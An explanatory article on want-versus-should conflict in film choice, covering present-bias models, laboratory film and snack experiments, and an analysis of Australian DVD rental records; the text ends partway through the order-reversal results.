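# Want-versus-should choices in film, video and media consumption records

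## Choosing a film for later and choosing one for now

Film choice is one everyday setting where psychologists and economists study want/should conflict, the tension between what a person would enjoy now and what they believe will do more good over time. For example, a subscriber to a DVD-by-mail service might put a history documentary at the top of her list on Monday, with an action film just below it. Both discs arrive by Friday, but on Saturday night she plays the action film and leaves the documentary in its envelope for another two weeks.

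Her Monday decision was an advance choice, about what to watch later, and her Saturday decision was an immediate choice, about what to watch now. If many people behave as she does, films like the documentary will turn up more often in advance choices than in immediate ones. This difference is the want/should gap, and researchers can look for it in experiments and company records. Her two choices alone can't establish it, because she may have had a bad week or a guest who dislikes documentaries.

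### Should films and want films

A should film is a film whose benefits are mainly long-term, such as what a viewer learns from a documentary. A want film is one whose benefits are mainly immediate, such as the fun of an action film. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, turn this into a definition for any pair of options. It uses utility, the economist's term for whatever satisfaction or benefit a person gets. One option is the want option relative to another if it meets two conditions:

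1. It yields more utility at the moment of consumption.
2. It yields less utility over all later periods added together, with ordinary discounting of the future.

Their example compares a blockbuster with a History Channel documentary. The blockbuster is more exciting to watch, while the documentary is more likely to leave the viewer with something useful, such as better conversation or a better decision. Because the definition is relative, a courtroom drama can be the should film when compared with a slasher and the want film when compared with a lecture on tax law. Which film a person ought to watch depends on the immediate and later benefits combined, and a want film can be enjoyable enough to have the higher total.

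Researchers can't directly observe whether a film is a "want" or a "should", so they ask people to rate it. An appendix to Katherine Milkman's doctoral thesis, *Studies of Intrapersonal Conflict and its Implications* (2009), contains the instructions given to one group of raters. They scored each DVD on two separate scales from 1 to 7, one for want and one for should. A want DVD is one that someone would choose "for the pure enjoyment of it". A should DVD is one that someone would feel compelled to watch, perhaps because it promises to improve the viewer intellectually or socially. Raters had to imagine a customer who had just picked the film in a video store and score that customer's likely motives, ignoring their own tastes.

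These instructions don't quite match the formal definition, because the ratings are based on why someone would watch a film rather than when its benefits arrive. A film someone watches to impress a colleague gets a high should score even if the colleague never asks about it. The ratings are therefore a reasonable but imperfect substitute for the formal definition.

The instructions also told raters that one DVD could score high on both scales. A gripping war film might do so, while a limp sequel might score low on both, so want and should are not strict opposites. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) report a correlation of −0.22 between the average want and should scores of 500 films, which means that one score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. They then subtract the want score from the should score to place each film on a single scale,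 where a film that scores six on both gets the same position as one that scores two on both. Losing this distinction matters less for studying timing, because a film that beats its rival on both scales ought to be chosen regardless of timing. Want and should conflict only when each film in a pair leads on one scale.

### What queues, watchlists and viewing logs record

A queue is a subscriber's ordered list of DVDs for a rental company to send. When she returns a disc, the company mails the highest film on her list that it has in stock. Adding a title to the queue or moving it up or down is an advance choice, because the disc will reach her days or weeks later. Deciding which of the discs at home to play first is an immediate choice. The company has no record of that choice, only the dates when it shipped each disc and got it back. Anyone who works with rental data, as Milkman and her co-authors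 did with the Australian company Quickflix, has to infer the choice from those dates.

Streaming services record immediate choices more directly than advance ones. Their timed viewing logs show what each user played, often along with the alternatives on the screen. Advance choices appear in the watchlist, where users save titles for later. Saving a title is a weaker act than ranking it in a rental-by-mail queue, because a user can save two hundred films without having to choose among them. Playing a film from the watchlist is an immediate choice, even though the user made an earlier advance choice to save it. Some plays are barely choices at all, as when the next episode starts automatically.

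### Two selves with different horizons

One common account of the Monday and Saturday decisions treats the subscriber as if she were two people. The best-known version in economics is the planner and the doer, from *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981). A working-paper version (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) compares a person to an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period. Each doer controls consumption in its own period and gets utility only from that consumption. The planner's utility depends on the utility of all the doers.

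Thaler likes to explain the model with a story about a dinner party. In a lecture that Chicago Booth published, he recalls taking a bowl of cashews away from his guests, fellow economics students, who thanked him and then wondered why. In standard theory, an extra option can't hurt because one can always turn it down, but the guests doubted that they would turn down the nuts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) likewise explains that, in the model, people can work out the best plan and still fail to carry it out because of self-control problems.

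Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998), in *Negotiating with yourself and losing*, describe a tension between what people want to do and what they think they should do. They use it to explain why the same person can reverse their ranking of the options from one occasion to another. Later writers call the two sides the want self and the should self. O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002), in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, report three studies that support the distinction and conclude that behaviour follows the want self more closely.

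*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of how people trade off present against future, describes a related model by Fudenberg and Levine that could explain why the should self gets its way on Monday. In the model, the short-run self cares only about immediate pleasure. A binding choice for next week offers none, so the long-run self can make it without resistance. Overruling the short-run self takes effort when the choice is for tonight, because immediate pleasure is then at stake. On this account, the subscriber can easily pick the documentary when no film is about to start.

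### Present bias

The other usual account needs only one self. Present bias is extra weight on immediate payoffs, and economists commonly write it as

U = u(0) + β Σ δ^t u(t), with the sum running over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

U is the total value of an option at the moment of choosing, u(0) is its utility in the current period, and u(t) is its utility t periods later. Σ is the sum of the later terms. The discount factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, reduces utility a little more for each further period of waiting. The factor β (beta), also between 0 and 1, reduces all later utility by the same proportion, however long the wait. When β = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary discounting. According to Ericson and Laibson, typical estimates put δ near 1 and β well below 1.

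In this example, the subscriber has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so she halves the value of any future benefit, however long the delay. The want film gives her a benefit of 6 while she watches it and nothing afterwards. The should film gives her 3 while she watches and 5 later.

| | Utility while watching | Utility later | Value a week ahead | Value tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want film | 6 | 0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 6 |
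| Should film | 3 | 5 | 0.5 × (3 + 5) = 4 | 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 |

When a viewer chooses a week ahead, every payoff lies in the future, so β halves them all and the should film has the higher value, 4 to 3. When the viewer chooses for tonight, the pleasure of watching counts in full and β halves only the later benefit, so the ranking reverses and the want film is higher, 6 to 5.5.

If she plays the documentary, she gives up 3 points of fun that night for 5 points later. A week ahead she compares 5 with 3 and prefers the documentary, but on the night she compares 2.5 with 3 and no longer does. Ericson and Laibson give the general condition for this reversal, when δ = 1, as b > c > βb, where c is the immediate cost and b is the delayed benefit. Here that is 5 > 3 > 2.5.

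Present bias reverses some choices and leaves many unchanged. The subscriber would pick the action film on both days if the documentary's later benefit were only 2, and the documentary on both days if it were 8. With her β and an immediate loss of 3, she switches only when the later benefit is between 3 and 6. A person with β = 0.7 choosing between the original two films would value the documentary at 6.5 tonight and watch it. A small want/should gap in a set of records therefore doesn't necessarily mean that present bias is weak, because most of the pairs people face may fall outside the range where it changes their choice.

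Plain impatience can't explain why the subscriber changes her mind. If β is 1, then however low δ is, a subscriber who chooses the action film on Saturday will also have ranked it first on Monday, because the extra delay multiplies both films' values by the same factor. Shefrin and Thaler show this with a graph of two rewards, a small one that comes soon and a larger one that comes later. Under constant discounting, the two value curves never cross. When the discount rate is higher for short delays, they can cross shortly before the small reward is due, and the person changes her mind at that point.

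In their 2008 review, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman apply the model to two Steven Spielberg films. Someone choosing a film for tomorrow night picks *Schindler's List* if it offers the greater total benefit, but may watch *Jurassic Park* when tomorrow comes.

People with the same present bias can differ in how much of this they foresee. A subscriber who knows about her bias might order only the documentary, so that she has nothing else to watch on Saturday, while one who doesn't will order both discs and expect to start with the documentary.

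The two accounts describe Saturday evening differently. In the planner and doer model, a person has two sets of preferences at once, which fits the experience of feeling torn. In the formula, a person has one set at any given time, and it shifts as the film gets nearer. Under both accounts, people choose more should films when choosing in advance, so a gap between advance and immediate choices in the records cannot show which account is right.

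Neither account establishes that Monday's choice was the right one. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" implies a mistake. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who at three in the afternoon would rather have fish for dinner but at dinner time would rather have meat. He has no reason to buy fish unless there is a further reason to trust his afternoon preference.

### What a test needs

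To detect a reversal, a researcher needs to see the same person choose among the same options twice, once for watching sooner and once for watching later. Milkman and colleagues (2009) similarly write that a direct test follows the same consumers through decisions that take effect at different times. They note that earlier field studies of saving and gym attendance did follow individuals, but examined whether people did one virtuous thing rather than how they re-ranked a set of goods.

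Each requirement prevents a particular mistake. If the people differ, the gap may only mean that people who like making lists also like documentaries. If the options differ, the documentary may just have been out of stock, or the home screen on Saturday may have been full of action films. Without two choice times, there is nothing to compare. An experimenter can relax the first requirement by randomly assigning people to choose for now or for later, which makes the two groups alike on average.

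Even a clear reversal of choices doesn't establish that preferences have reversed. Ericson and Laibson define consistent preferences with circumstances held fixed, including details such as a twisted ankle that makes exercise a bad idea. Suppose the subscriber would have said on Monday, "the documentary, unless I'm exhausted." If she is exhausted on Saturday and plays the action film, she departs from her queue but follows her preferences. Rental and streaming records rarely show whether a viewer was exhausted.

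A viewing log alone can't show whether a viewer is present-biased. If documentaries make up 5% of what a user plays, the catalogue may hold few of them, the service may seldom display them, or the user may not care for them. Two viewers based on the worked example could also leave the same log for Saturday night. The first is the subscriber with β = 0.5, who ranks the documentary first on Monday but plays the action film on Saturday. The second has no present bias (β = 1) but gets only 2 points of later benefit from the documentary, so he values it at 5, against 6 for the action film, and chooses the action film every time. The two viewers differ in their choices on Monday, which the log does not record.

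Comparing the log with the watchlist is useful but requires care, because people may save the titles they are afraid of forgetting and watch the blockbuster everyone is talking about without saving it first. A watchlist with many documentaries would then partly reflect which titles people need to be reminded of. It is safer to compare only titles the user has saved, looking at which one they play first when several are available on the same evening.

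## Experiments that vary when a film is chosen

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, compared two ways of choosing films. Some people chose several films at one sitting to watch on different days (simultaneous choice). Others chose each film shortly before watching it (sequential choice). Every sequential choice was therefore immediate, while most simultaneous choices were made in advance.

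The researchers predicted that simultaneous choosers would pick more should films, because they would watch most of their films later, and present bias has less effect on choices about what to watch later. They also predicted that simultaneous choosers would pick a wider mix, because people tend to spread their choices when they make several at once. The experiment confirmed both predictions, as did a second one in which people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw.

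### The films and the viewing dates

In the film experiment, according to an account quoted in The Washington Times (2010), participants picked three films from a list of 24, watched one right away, and watched the other two at two-day intervals. The lowbrow titles included *Sleepless in Seattle* and *Mrs. Doubtfire*, and the highbrow ones included *Schindler's List* and *The Piano*. Most people picked *Schindler's List* as one of their three, but most didn't choose it for the first day.

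"Highbrow" and "lowbrow" were the researchers' labels. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, used the same categories in a later experiment and described them to their raters. A highbrow film may have subtitles or a depressing plot and may give less immediate pleasure, but it enriches the viewer educationally or culturally. A lowbrow film offers little of that enrichment but is good for entertainment and relaxation. These descriptions roughly match should films and want films, although subtitles and depressing plots aren't part of the formal definition.

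Lecture slides by the economist Ben Bushong give a share for each viewing date. According to Bushong (2022), in *Applications of Present Bias*, the results were:

| Viewing date | Chose a lowbrow film | Chose a highbrow film |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 66% | 34% |
| In 7 days | 37% | 63% |
| In 14 days | 29% | 71% |

These percentages need some caution because they come from a teaching summary whose delays differ from those in the newspaper account, where the whole experiment takes four days. The blog post *four weddings and discount rate* (2009) reports similar figures from a talk by the economist David Laibson. About 60% chose the lowbrow film for that night, and the proportions roughly reversed when people chose a week ahead. The post doesn't name the study, but its lowbrow example, *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, is also on Bushong's slides, so it probably describes the same result and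 adds little independent support. All these accounts agree that people chose highbrow films more often when choosing for later, and this is more reliable than the exact size of the change.

### Separating delay from variety

A person who chooses three films for different days, instead of one for tonight, will watch some of them later and is also choosing a set. Either difference could lead her to choose more "should" films.

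Choosing a set matters because people tend to pick more variety when they choose several items together for future use than when they choose each one just before using it. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, use that name for this tendency and build on an experiment by Itamar Simonson in which people chose three snacks for three separate days. When people chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% when they chose each snack on its own day.

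Some variety makes sense when items come close together, because a second orange is less appealing straight after the first. By tomorrow, though, an orange may be as good as ever. Read and Loewenstein describe this with a formula for the value of a bundle of two goods. As the gap between servings grows, the value approaches

k = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂

Here k is the value of the bundle, q₁ and q₂ are the quantities of the two goods, and a₁ and a₂ measure how much the person likes each one. Suppose she rates her favourite snack 6 and her second choice 4. With long gaps between snacks, three of the favourite are worth 18, while two of the favourite and one of the other are worth 16. She therefore does best by eating her favourite every time.

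Read and Loewenstein tested three ways the extra variety might be rational, and their results supported none of them. People might be hedging because they are unsure what they like, sampling snacks to learn for the future, or wanting variety all along but losing track of their earlier picks when choosing one at a time. To test these explanations, they let some participants taste the snacks before choosing, gave others samples right after choosing, and reminded some sequential choosers of what they had already picked.

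They instead attribute the bias mainly to two mechanisms, time contraction and choice bracketing. In time contraction, people treat a long gap as if it were short, so they expect to be tired of their favourite when they won't be. In choice bracketing, people treat choices that arrive together as a set to vary, but treat each choice that arrives separately as a chance to pick their favourite.

Few people would pick the same film for three nights, so people spread their choices across kinds of film. This habit will add highbrow films in a group that mostly prefers lowbrow ones, even if nobody's liking for documentaries changes with delay, and will add comedies in a group that mostly prefers highbrow films. Delay, by contrast, ought to favour "should" films in both groups.

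Different comparisons pick up different effects:

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First day's film: sequential group against simultaneous group | Whether people choose other films at the same sitting | Effect of choosing a set |
| Simultaneous group: first day's film against later films | Viewing date | Effect of delay, mixed with preferences about order |
| Later days' films: sequential group against simultaneous group | Both | Both effects together |
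| One film per person: for tonight or for next week | Viewing date | Effect of delay alone |

If the same people picked all three films together, a taste for variety could produce the shares on Bushong's slides, where the highbrow share doubles between tonight and 14 days. The doubling would then be weaker evidence for an effect of delay than it looks. For example, among 100 viewers, 34 might like highbrow films best and pick three of them. The other 66 like lowbrow films best, but each includes one highbrow film for variety and saves it for later. If 29 of them schedule it for the second date and 37 for the third, the highbrow shares are 34%, 63% and 71%. None of these viewers has present bias or would want to change the plan when the day came.

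The example depends on people putting their favourites first, as an ordinarily impatient person would. But Khan and Dhar cite earlier research in which people who scheduled several experiences together tended to save the best for last, so the variety explanation is possible but needs an assumption that may be wrong. The explanation also can't be simple alternation. Time contraction predicts that people who choose two items of one kind and one of another will often put the odd one in the middle, which would bring the highbrow share on the third date back down towards its starting level.

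Giving each person a single choice avoids the problem, because variety can't affect the answer when there is only one thing to pick. Milkman and colleagues describe an experiment with money in which Ainslie and Haendel (1983) offered one group a hypothetical choice between $50 immediately and $100 in six months, and another group a choice between $50 in 12 months and $100 in 18 months. A film version would give all participants the same list and ask half to choose one film for tonight and the other half to choose one for next week.

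### When future choices encourage indulgence

People who choose simultaneously pick their later films in advance. More often, people know they will choose again but leave those choices open. Khan and Dhar found that knowing they will choose again can make people more indulgent in the current choice.

In one film experiment, 80 undergraduates at a university on the US East Coast completed a survey in return for a free film rental. The researchers told half the students about that rental only, and told the other half that the survey would run for two weeks and that they would choose another free rental the following week. Everyone then picked a film for the current weekend from four highbrow and four lowbrow titles. Of the 40 students who knew of only one rental, 23 (57.5%) chose a lowbrow film, compared with 32 of the 40 (80%) who expected a second.

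Khan and Dhar attribute this effect to optimism. A student who expects to choose again can tell herself that she'll watch the serious film next week, so she feels less guilty about choosing the comedy now.

Someone who picks a comedy when she expects to choose again may just want one of each, with the comedy first. To test this, the researchers ran a similar experiment with magazines and recorded the second choice as well. Sixty women on an MBA course in South Asia chose among *The Economist*, *Fortune* and two lowbrow magazines. In the first week, 83% of those expecting another choice picked a lowbrow magazine, compared with 53% of those who weren't. If those expecting another choice had wanted one of each, they should have picked fewer lowbrow magazines than the other group in week two. They picked slightly more, 53% against 40%, although a difference that small could easily be chance.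 Over both weeks, lowbrow magazines made up 68% of their choices and 47% of the other group's.

A further test, with 66 women, checked the optimism directly. Of those asked to predict which magazine they would want the following week, 67% named a highbrow one, compared with 36% of those who chose when the week arrived. This is close to a want/should gap for a single item, since both figures concern the same week and the same four magazines. But it isn't a clean test of delay, because the predictions weren't binding and the women knew they would also be choosing a magazine for the current week. Some may have named *The Economist* for next week because they wanted something lighter now.

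The researchers used snacks to test the role of guilt. Women who expected to choose between a cookie and a plain yogurt again the following week anticipated less guilt about the cookie than women who saw a single choice (3.16 versus 4.60 on a seven-point scale). They also chose the cookie more often (83% versus 57%). When the following week's choice was among films instead, only 63% chose the cookie, which suggests that the chance to choose a documentary later does little to justify choosing a cookie now. In another experiment, 47.5% of participants chose the cookie when they saw a single choice, and 70% did when they expected to choose again. The share rose to 90% when the researchers told participants they would definitely receive yogurt the following week.

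This conflicts with another prediction about the effect of thinking ahead. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, argue that considering choices together generally leads to better results, because people can then take all the consequences into account. In the standard example, the harm from one cigarette looks trivial beside the pleasure, but the harm from smoking a pack a day for a year does not. By the same logic, a person who considers a whole year of Saturday nights together might decide to start watching the documentaries.

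The two predictions conflict when a person chooses one film now and knows she will make similar choices later, but doesn't make them yet. If she expects to keep choosing the way she does tonight, the benefits she would lose by choosing comedies add up, and the documentary looks better. If she sees next week's choice as separate, she can watch the comedy now and intend to choose a documentary then. Khan and Dhar accept that the first belief may be natural for addictive or habitual consumption. The second seems more likely for films, because choosing one comedy hardly commits anyone to choosing more.

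Khan and Dhar's finding is compatible with the main 1999 result. A simultaneous chooser who picks *The Piano* for next week has already made that choice, while Khan and Dhar's participants could intend to be virtuous next week and then change their minds. But the finding complicates the comparison between the two groups in the film experiment. If the sequential choosers knew that more choices were coming, they may have picked more lowbrow films for that reason, and the difference between the groups would then overstate the effect of delay. Choosing a set may also make the first day's film more indulgent, just as guaranteed yogurt next week made the cookie more popular.

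### Replication

*Choice Bracketing revisited* (2025) repeated seven experiments with 896 Americans recruited online and found support for six. It is a registered report in *Royal Society Open Science*, so the journal reviewed the plan before the data were collected. Four of the six had effects above 0.31 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, and the other two had standardized differences between groups above 0.29. The seventh had a Cramér's V of 0.02, almost no effect.

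The report is good evidence that grouping choices can change what people choose, an idea that Read and Loewenstein's account of the diversification bias partly depends on. It is weaker evidence about films, because the seven experiments come from the studies reviewed in *Choice Bracketing*, a different paper from *Mixing virtue and vice*, though Read and Loewenstein co-wrote both in 1999. Six successes out of seven support bracketing in general, but they don't specifically support the claim that people choose more "should" films when they choose a set.

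The replication team also urges researchers to define bracketing more clearly and to state hypotheses that evidence could refute. The work on films and magazines shows why. *Choice Bracketing* predicts that thinking about several choices together will increase self-control, while Khan and Dhar predict that it will reduce it, so without a clearer definition almost any result could count as a success.

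It is unclear whether anyone has directly replicated the 1999 film experiment. Khan and Dhar used the same film categories, but everyone in their film experiment chose for the same weekend, so the experiment can't test the effect of delay. A direct replication would need simultaneous and sequential choosers, real viewing dates, and a record of which film each person picked for each date.

### Samples, free rentals and labels

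In Khan and Dhar's film experiment, nine more people out of 40 picked a lowbrow film. The difference is 22.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 42 points, so the true effect could be very large or negligible. Their magazine and snack experiments found effects in the same direction, which supports the result. But experiments this small often miss real effects. Even if the true effects were exactly as large as reported, all four experiments (one film, one magazine and two snack) would reach statistical significance only about one time in six, by a rough calculation. This suggests that the published effects may be somewhat too large. The same check isn't possible for the 1999 shares because Bushong's slides give percentages without counts. Bushong also warns that this type of data makes β, the measure of present bias, hard to estimate.

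Choosing a free rental is more realistic than answering a questionnaire but less realistic than choosing a film on an ordinary evening. Someone who gives up on a free subtitled film after 20 minutes has lost no money, so she may be more adventurous than a paying customer. This can't create a gap between two groups that both get free films, but it could change the size of the gap. Khan and Dhar's students never received the film they picked. After they chose, the researchers explained the experiment and gave everyone a $5 Blockbuster coupon. The students believed the choice was real when they made it, but they were choosing for the weekend, which may have been days away for many of them.

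The labels "vice" and "virtue" are a bigger problem. *More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004) includes an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who objected to applying them to films because, apart from wasted time, the films differ little in their downsides for the viewer. He has a point about "vice", since a comedy does nobody any harm. But the objection does not apply to the want/should distinction, which only requires the comedy to bring fewer later benefits than the documentary.

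Khan and Dhar checked their labels with raters, but the check was easy to pass because they had already picked eight films that other raters placed clearly at the highbrow or lowbrow end. They then defined a vice as something tempting that people feel more guilty about choosing, and a virtue as something less tempting but possibly more beneficial in the long run. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.96. The experiments use the clearest cases, and most films people choose between are probably more mixed, since want and should scores were only weakly related across Milkman's 500 rental films.

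A label that a researcher gives a film in advance can also be wrong for a particular viewer. One commenter on Farrell's post had rented *Before Sunrise* and *Lost in Translation* with his wife. They watched *Before Sunrise* first because they had already seen it, which made it the easy choice.

*Schindler's List* raises a similar difficulty. If the newspaper account is right that most participants picked it, this one film made up a large share of the highbrow choices. It is also more than three hours long, so some people may have put it off because they didn't have time that night, and they might have done the same with a comedy of that length.

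The lottery experiment in *Mixing virtue and vice* partly answers this worry. An instant-win ticket and a prize-draw ticket differ in when they pay out, and neither has subtitles, a running time or much cultural prestige. Simultaneous choosers picked more of the "virtuous" option there too, so the film result probably doesn't come entirely from features specific to highbrow films. But these choosers were also picking a set of tickets, so this experiment has the same difficulty separating delay from variety.

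## What DVD rental records show

People in the film experiments chose from short lists that researchers had made, and often expected to pay nothing. Milkman and colleagues wanted to know whether the same pattern appears when customers make their own lists, pay a subscription and watch at home. Building on the 1999 film experiment, they obtained four months of records from Quickflix, then Australia's second-largest online DVD rental company.

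The want/should gap could appear in DVD rental records in two ways. If customers put off watching should films, those discs will have a longer holding time, which is the number of days between the company shipping a disc and getting it back. If customers rank a should film above a want film but watch the want film first, they will return the two discs in the opposite order from their ranking, which is called an order reversal. Both patterns appear in the records, but both are small.

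### A plan with no late fees

Customers on Quickflix's most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee to have three discs at home at a time. They could keep a disc as long as they liked without a late fee, and Quickflix paid the postage. Exchanging one disc for the next typically took two days. The researchers left out customers on other plans so everyone in the data had the same reasons to keep a disc or send it back.

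A customer who left a documentary unopened for a month still paid for three discs but could exchange only the other two. This was easy to ignore on any given evening, and the plan left customers plenty of room to postpone. A shop that charged by the day would have pushed them to watch everything quickly, making any difference in how long they kept different kinds of films harder to see.

The records cover 101,545 discs that 4,474 customers rented between 1 March and 30 June 2006, or about 23 discs each. Quickflix also supplied the return dates of discs that came back after June, so the records include the slowest returns. The average holding time was 12 days, and 90% of discs were held for between 4 and 32 days. These times include a day or more in the post.

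### Scoring 17,258 films

The researchers took their should and want ratings from an earlier project, in which 145 American volunteers each scored 60 films drawn at random from a list of 1,040. The volunteers' average age was 25, and 70% were women. Each volunteer earned $15 and saw the same film descriptions that Netflix, the American rental company, showed its customers.

According to Milkman's thesis, the volunteers first took a short true-or-false quiz on the definitions of want and should. They then rated the films they had seen and, separately, the films they hadn't. Some of the scores come from people who knew only a film's description. This is less of a problem because customers often know no more than that when they add a film to their queue.

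Quickflix stocked 500 of the 1,040 films. For each of these, the researchers averaged the difference between the two ratings, the should-minus-want score, over the film's raters, of whom there were 8.6 on average. Individual raters disagreed a good deal. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between films, was only 0.21. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when the intraclass correlation is r:

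reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 8.58 and r = 0.21, this comes to 0.70, so about 70% of the variation in the average scores reflects real differences between the films, as this group sees them, and the rest is noise.

The payment scheme might have distorted the ratings, because it rewarded volunteers for guessing what other people would say. The researchers gave a $10 bonus to the 20% of volunteers whose ratings most often fell within one point of the average. As a check, they paid five research assistants a flat fee to rate all 500 films. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.68, and the main results hardly changed when the researchers used the assistants' ratings.

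That left more than 16,000 titles without any rating. The researchers fitted a regression to predict a film's average score from Quickflix's data on its genre labels, age classification, years since cinema release, time on DVD, average user rating, studio catalogue size and title length in characters. The documentary label raised the predicted score by 1.95 points, and the horror label lowered it by 1.01. Each year since release added about 0.02 points, so a film from 1966 scored almost a point higher than an otherwise identical film from 2006.

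In the regression, these attributes accounted for 44% of the variation in the average scores. The researchers then used the regression to score all 17,258 titles in Quickflix's database, and rescaled the scores so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 Australian documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, ranked as the strongest should film, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, ranked as the strongest want film.

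### What the scores leave out

Replacing the raters with a formula loses some information, because two American dramas with the same release date, classification and other attributes get the same score even if one is about a famine and the other a yacht race. The formula also makes the ratings look more consistent than they are. When the researchers put the assistants' ratings through the same procedure, the correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.68 to 0.93. Much of that rise is automatic, because both sets of predictions use the same list of attributes.

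A larger loss comes from using strangers' opinions at all. The intraclass correlation is 0.21, so one person's score for a film is a poor guide to another's. An Australian whose grandfather fought at Kokoda may be excited to rent *Kokoda Frontline*, while a young American rater sees it as a worthy old newsreel. A customer who dislikes violence may rent a gory thriller only because her friends keep talking about it.

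If such mismatches are random, they make the estimated gap too small, because some films classed as should films are want films for the people who rented them. A more serious error is also possible, because a high score partly reflects that a film is old, a documentary or a drama. If customers put off old films for a reason unrelated to the want-should distinction, the regression will wrongly attribute that delay to should films in general.

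### Holding time

The first test relates each disc's holding time to its score. The researchers used the logarithm of holding time so that the result can be read as a percentage change. They included customer fixed effects, which compare each customer's rentals with that customer's other rentals, because people who rent many documentaries might be slow to return everything. They also adjusted for the film's length, its rank and time in the queue, the number of discs the customer had already rented that year, and the day and week of shipping.

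Customers kept a film about 2% longer if it was one standard deviation further towards the should end, which is about five hours for a disc they would otherwise keep for ten days. People don't schedule films that precisely, so the increase is easier to picture as a few long delays. If customers kept roughly one rental in thirty a week longer and the others didn't change, the average would rise by about the same amount. The regression can't distinguish a slight delay in many rentals from a long delay in a few.

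To illustrate the result, the researchers estimated that the same customer would keep the documentary *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer, or about a day and a half, than *Alien vs. Predator*, a science-fiction thriller near the want end. This figure is a prediction from the fitted line, and the customers who rented one film need not have rented the other. It was already in an early draft, and Martin (2008), in the newspaper column *Sunday dollars+sense*, presented it instead as what renters typically do with the two discs.

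The two films are also unusually far apart. At 2% per standard deviation, a 17% difference means they are nearly eight standard deviations apart, whereas two films that a customer rented consecutively were typically about one apart. The 2% figure is therefore the better guide to an ordinary choice between discs. Age also explains part of the 17%. When the researchers estimated the effect of each attribute separately, every year since release added about 0.1% to holding time, so the sixty-odd years between these two films would add about 6%.

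More accurate scores would probably have produced a somewhat larger effect. The predicted scores capture 44% of the variance in the raters' averages, so their standard deviation is only about two-thirds as large. If the variation the formula misses matters as much per point as the variation it captures, a change of one standard deviation in the raters' averages would go with a difference of roughly 3%, which is still small.

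A film's length mattered little in the Quickflix records, though it may have led people to put off *Schindler's List* in the film experiment. Customers kept films that ran 90 minutes longer for only about 1% more time, and the researchers had already adjusted for length when they estimated the effect of the score.

However, holding time alone, like a viewing log, can't show that a customer ever preferred the documentary. The researchers also needed the order of her queue.

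### Documentaries, dramas and foreign films

The published abstract uses documentaries as its example of should films and action films as its example of want films. When Milkman and colleagues replaced the overall score with the separate attributes, neither the documentary nor the action label had a statistically significant effect on holding time. The table shows the effects of some genre labels on the raters' scores and on holding time. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

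| Genre label | Effect on should-minus-want score (points) | Effect on holding time |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | +1.95* | +1.1% |
| Australian | +1.15 | +3.4%* |
| Drama | +0.48* | +1.6%* |
| Foreign | +0.34 | +5.3%* |
| Music | −0.08 | +3.6%* |
| Action | −0.36* | −0.5% |
| Science fiction | −0.67* | −2.2%* |
| Comedy | −0.83* | −1.5%* |
| Horror | −1.01* | −1.0% |

The results for dramas, comedies and science fiction fit the theory. The results for documentaries fit less well, because the documentary label raised the should score more than any other label but made little visible difference to how long customers kept the disc. The true effect may still be larger than the estimated 1.1%. The article gives no standard errors, and the estimate could be very imprecise if customers rented few documentaries.

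The labels also overlap. *Kokoda Frontline* is a documentary, Australian and more than sixty years old, and each of those attributes has its own estimate. The 1.1% is what the documentary label adds once age and the other labels are accounted for. Many documentaries also aren't "should" choices, since someone who orders a film about surfing or a rock band probably expects to enjoy it.

Customers kept foreign films about 5% longer, the largest effect of any genre, although the raters didn't clearly regard them as should films. If most of them had subtitles, customers may have been too tired to read on a weeknight, which has little to do with whether the films offer long-term benefits. The raters saw nothing especially improving about music discs, but customers kept those longer too, perhaps because people play a concert more than once.

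Across all the attributes, effects on the score and effects on holding time correlated at 0.53. The researchers take this as a sign that the score captures the essence of what makes customers postpone a film. It would be safer to say that the score captures part of what makes them postpone it, since one set of effects accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the other.

Film type also matters little compared with other influences on holding time, presumably including whether the customer was away for the weekend. The regression with the single score had an R² of 0.5294. Replacing that score with the full list of attributes raised the R² only to 0.5301, which still left nearly half of the variation unexplained.

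### Discs that came back out of order

The second test comes closer to observing the same person choose twice among the same options. The researchers built a set of pairs from each customer's rentals according to three rules:

1. The customer rented the two films one after the other, and the first ranked higher in her queue.
2. By the researchers' estimate, the second disc reached her at least a day before Quickflix received the first one back.
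3. No film could be the second in one pair and the first in the next, because such pairs would not be independent.

This left 11,964 pairs from 3,079 customers. In 1,478 of them, about 12%, the second disc came back before the first.

The researchers then split the pairs by which film had the higher should-minus-want score. Customers returned 13.3% of 6,019 pairs in reverse order when they had ranked the more should-like film first, and 11.3% of 5,945 pairs when they had ranked the more want-like film first. Because reversals were nearly as common in the second group, most of them have nothing to do with the want/should gap.

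The raw difference was 2 percentage points, and it fell to 1.3 points with customer fixed effects and an adjustment for film length. A second analysis used the size of the difference between the two films' scores, not just its direction. The chance of a reversal rose by 0.8 points for each standard deviation by which the first film's score exceeded the second's.

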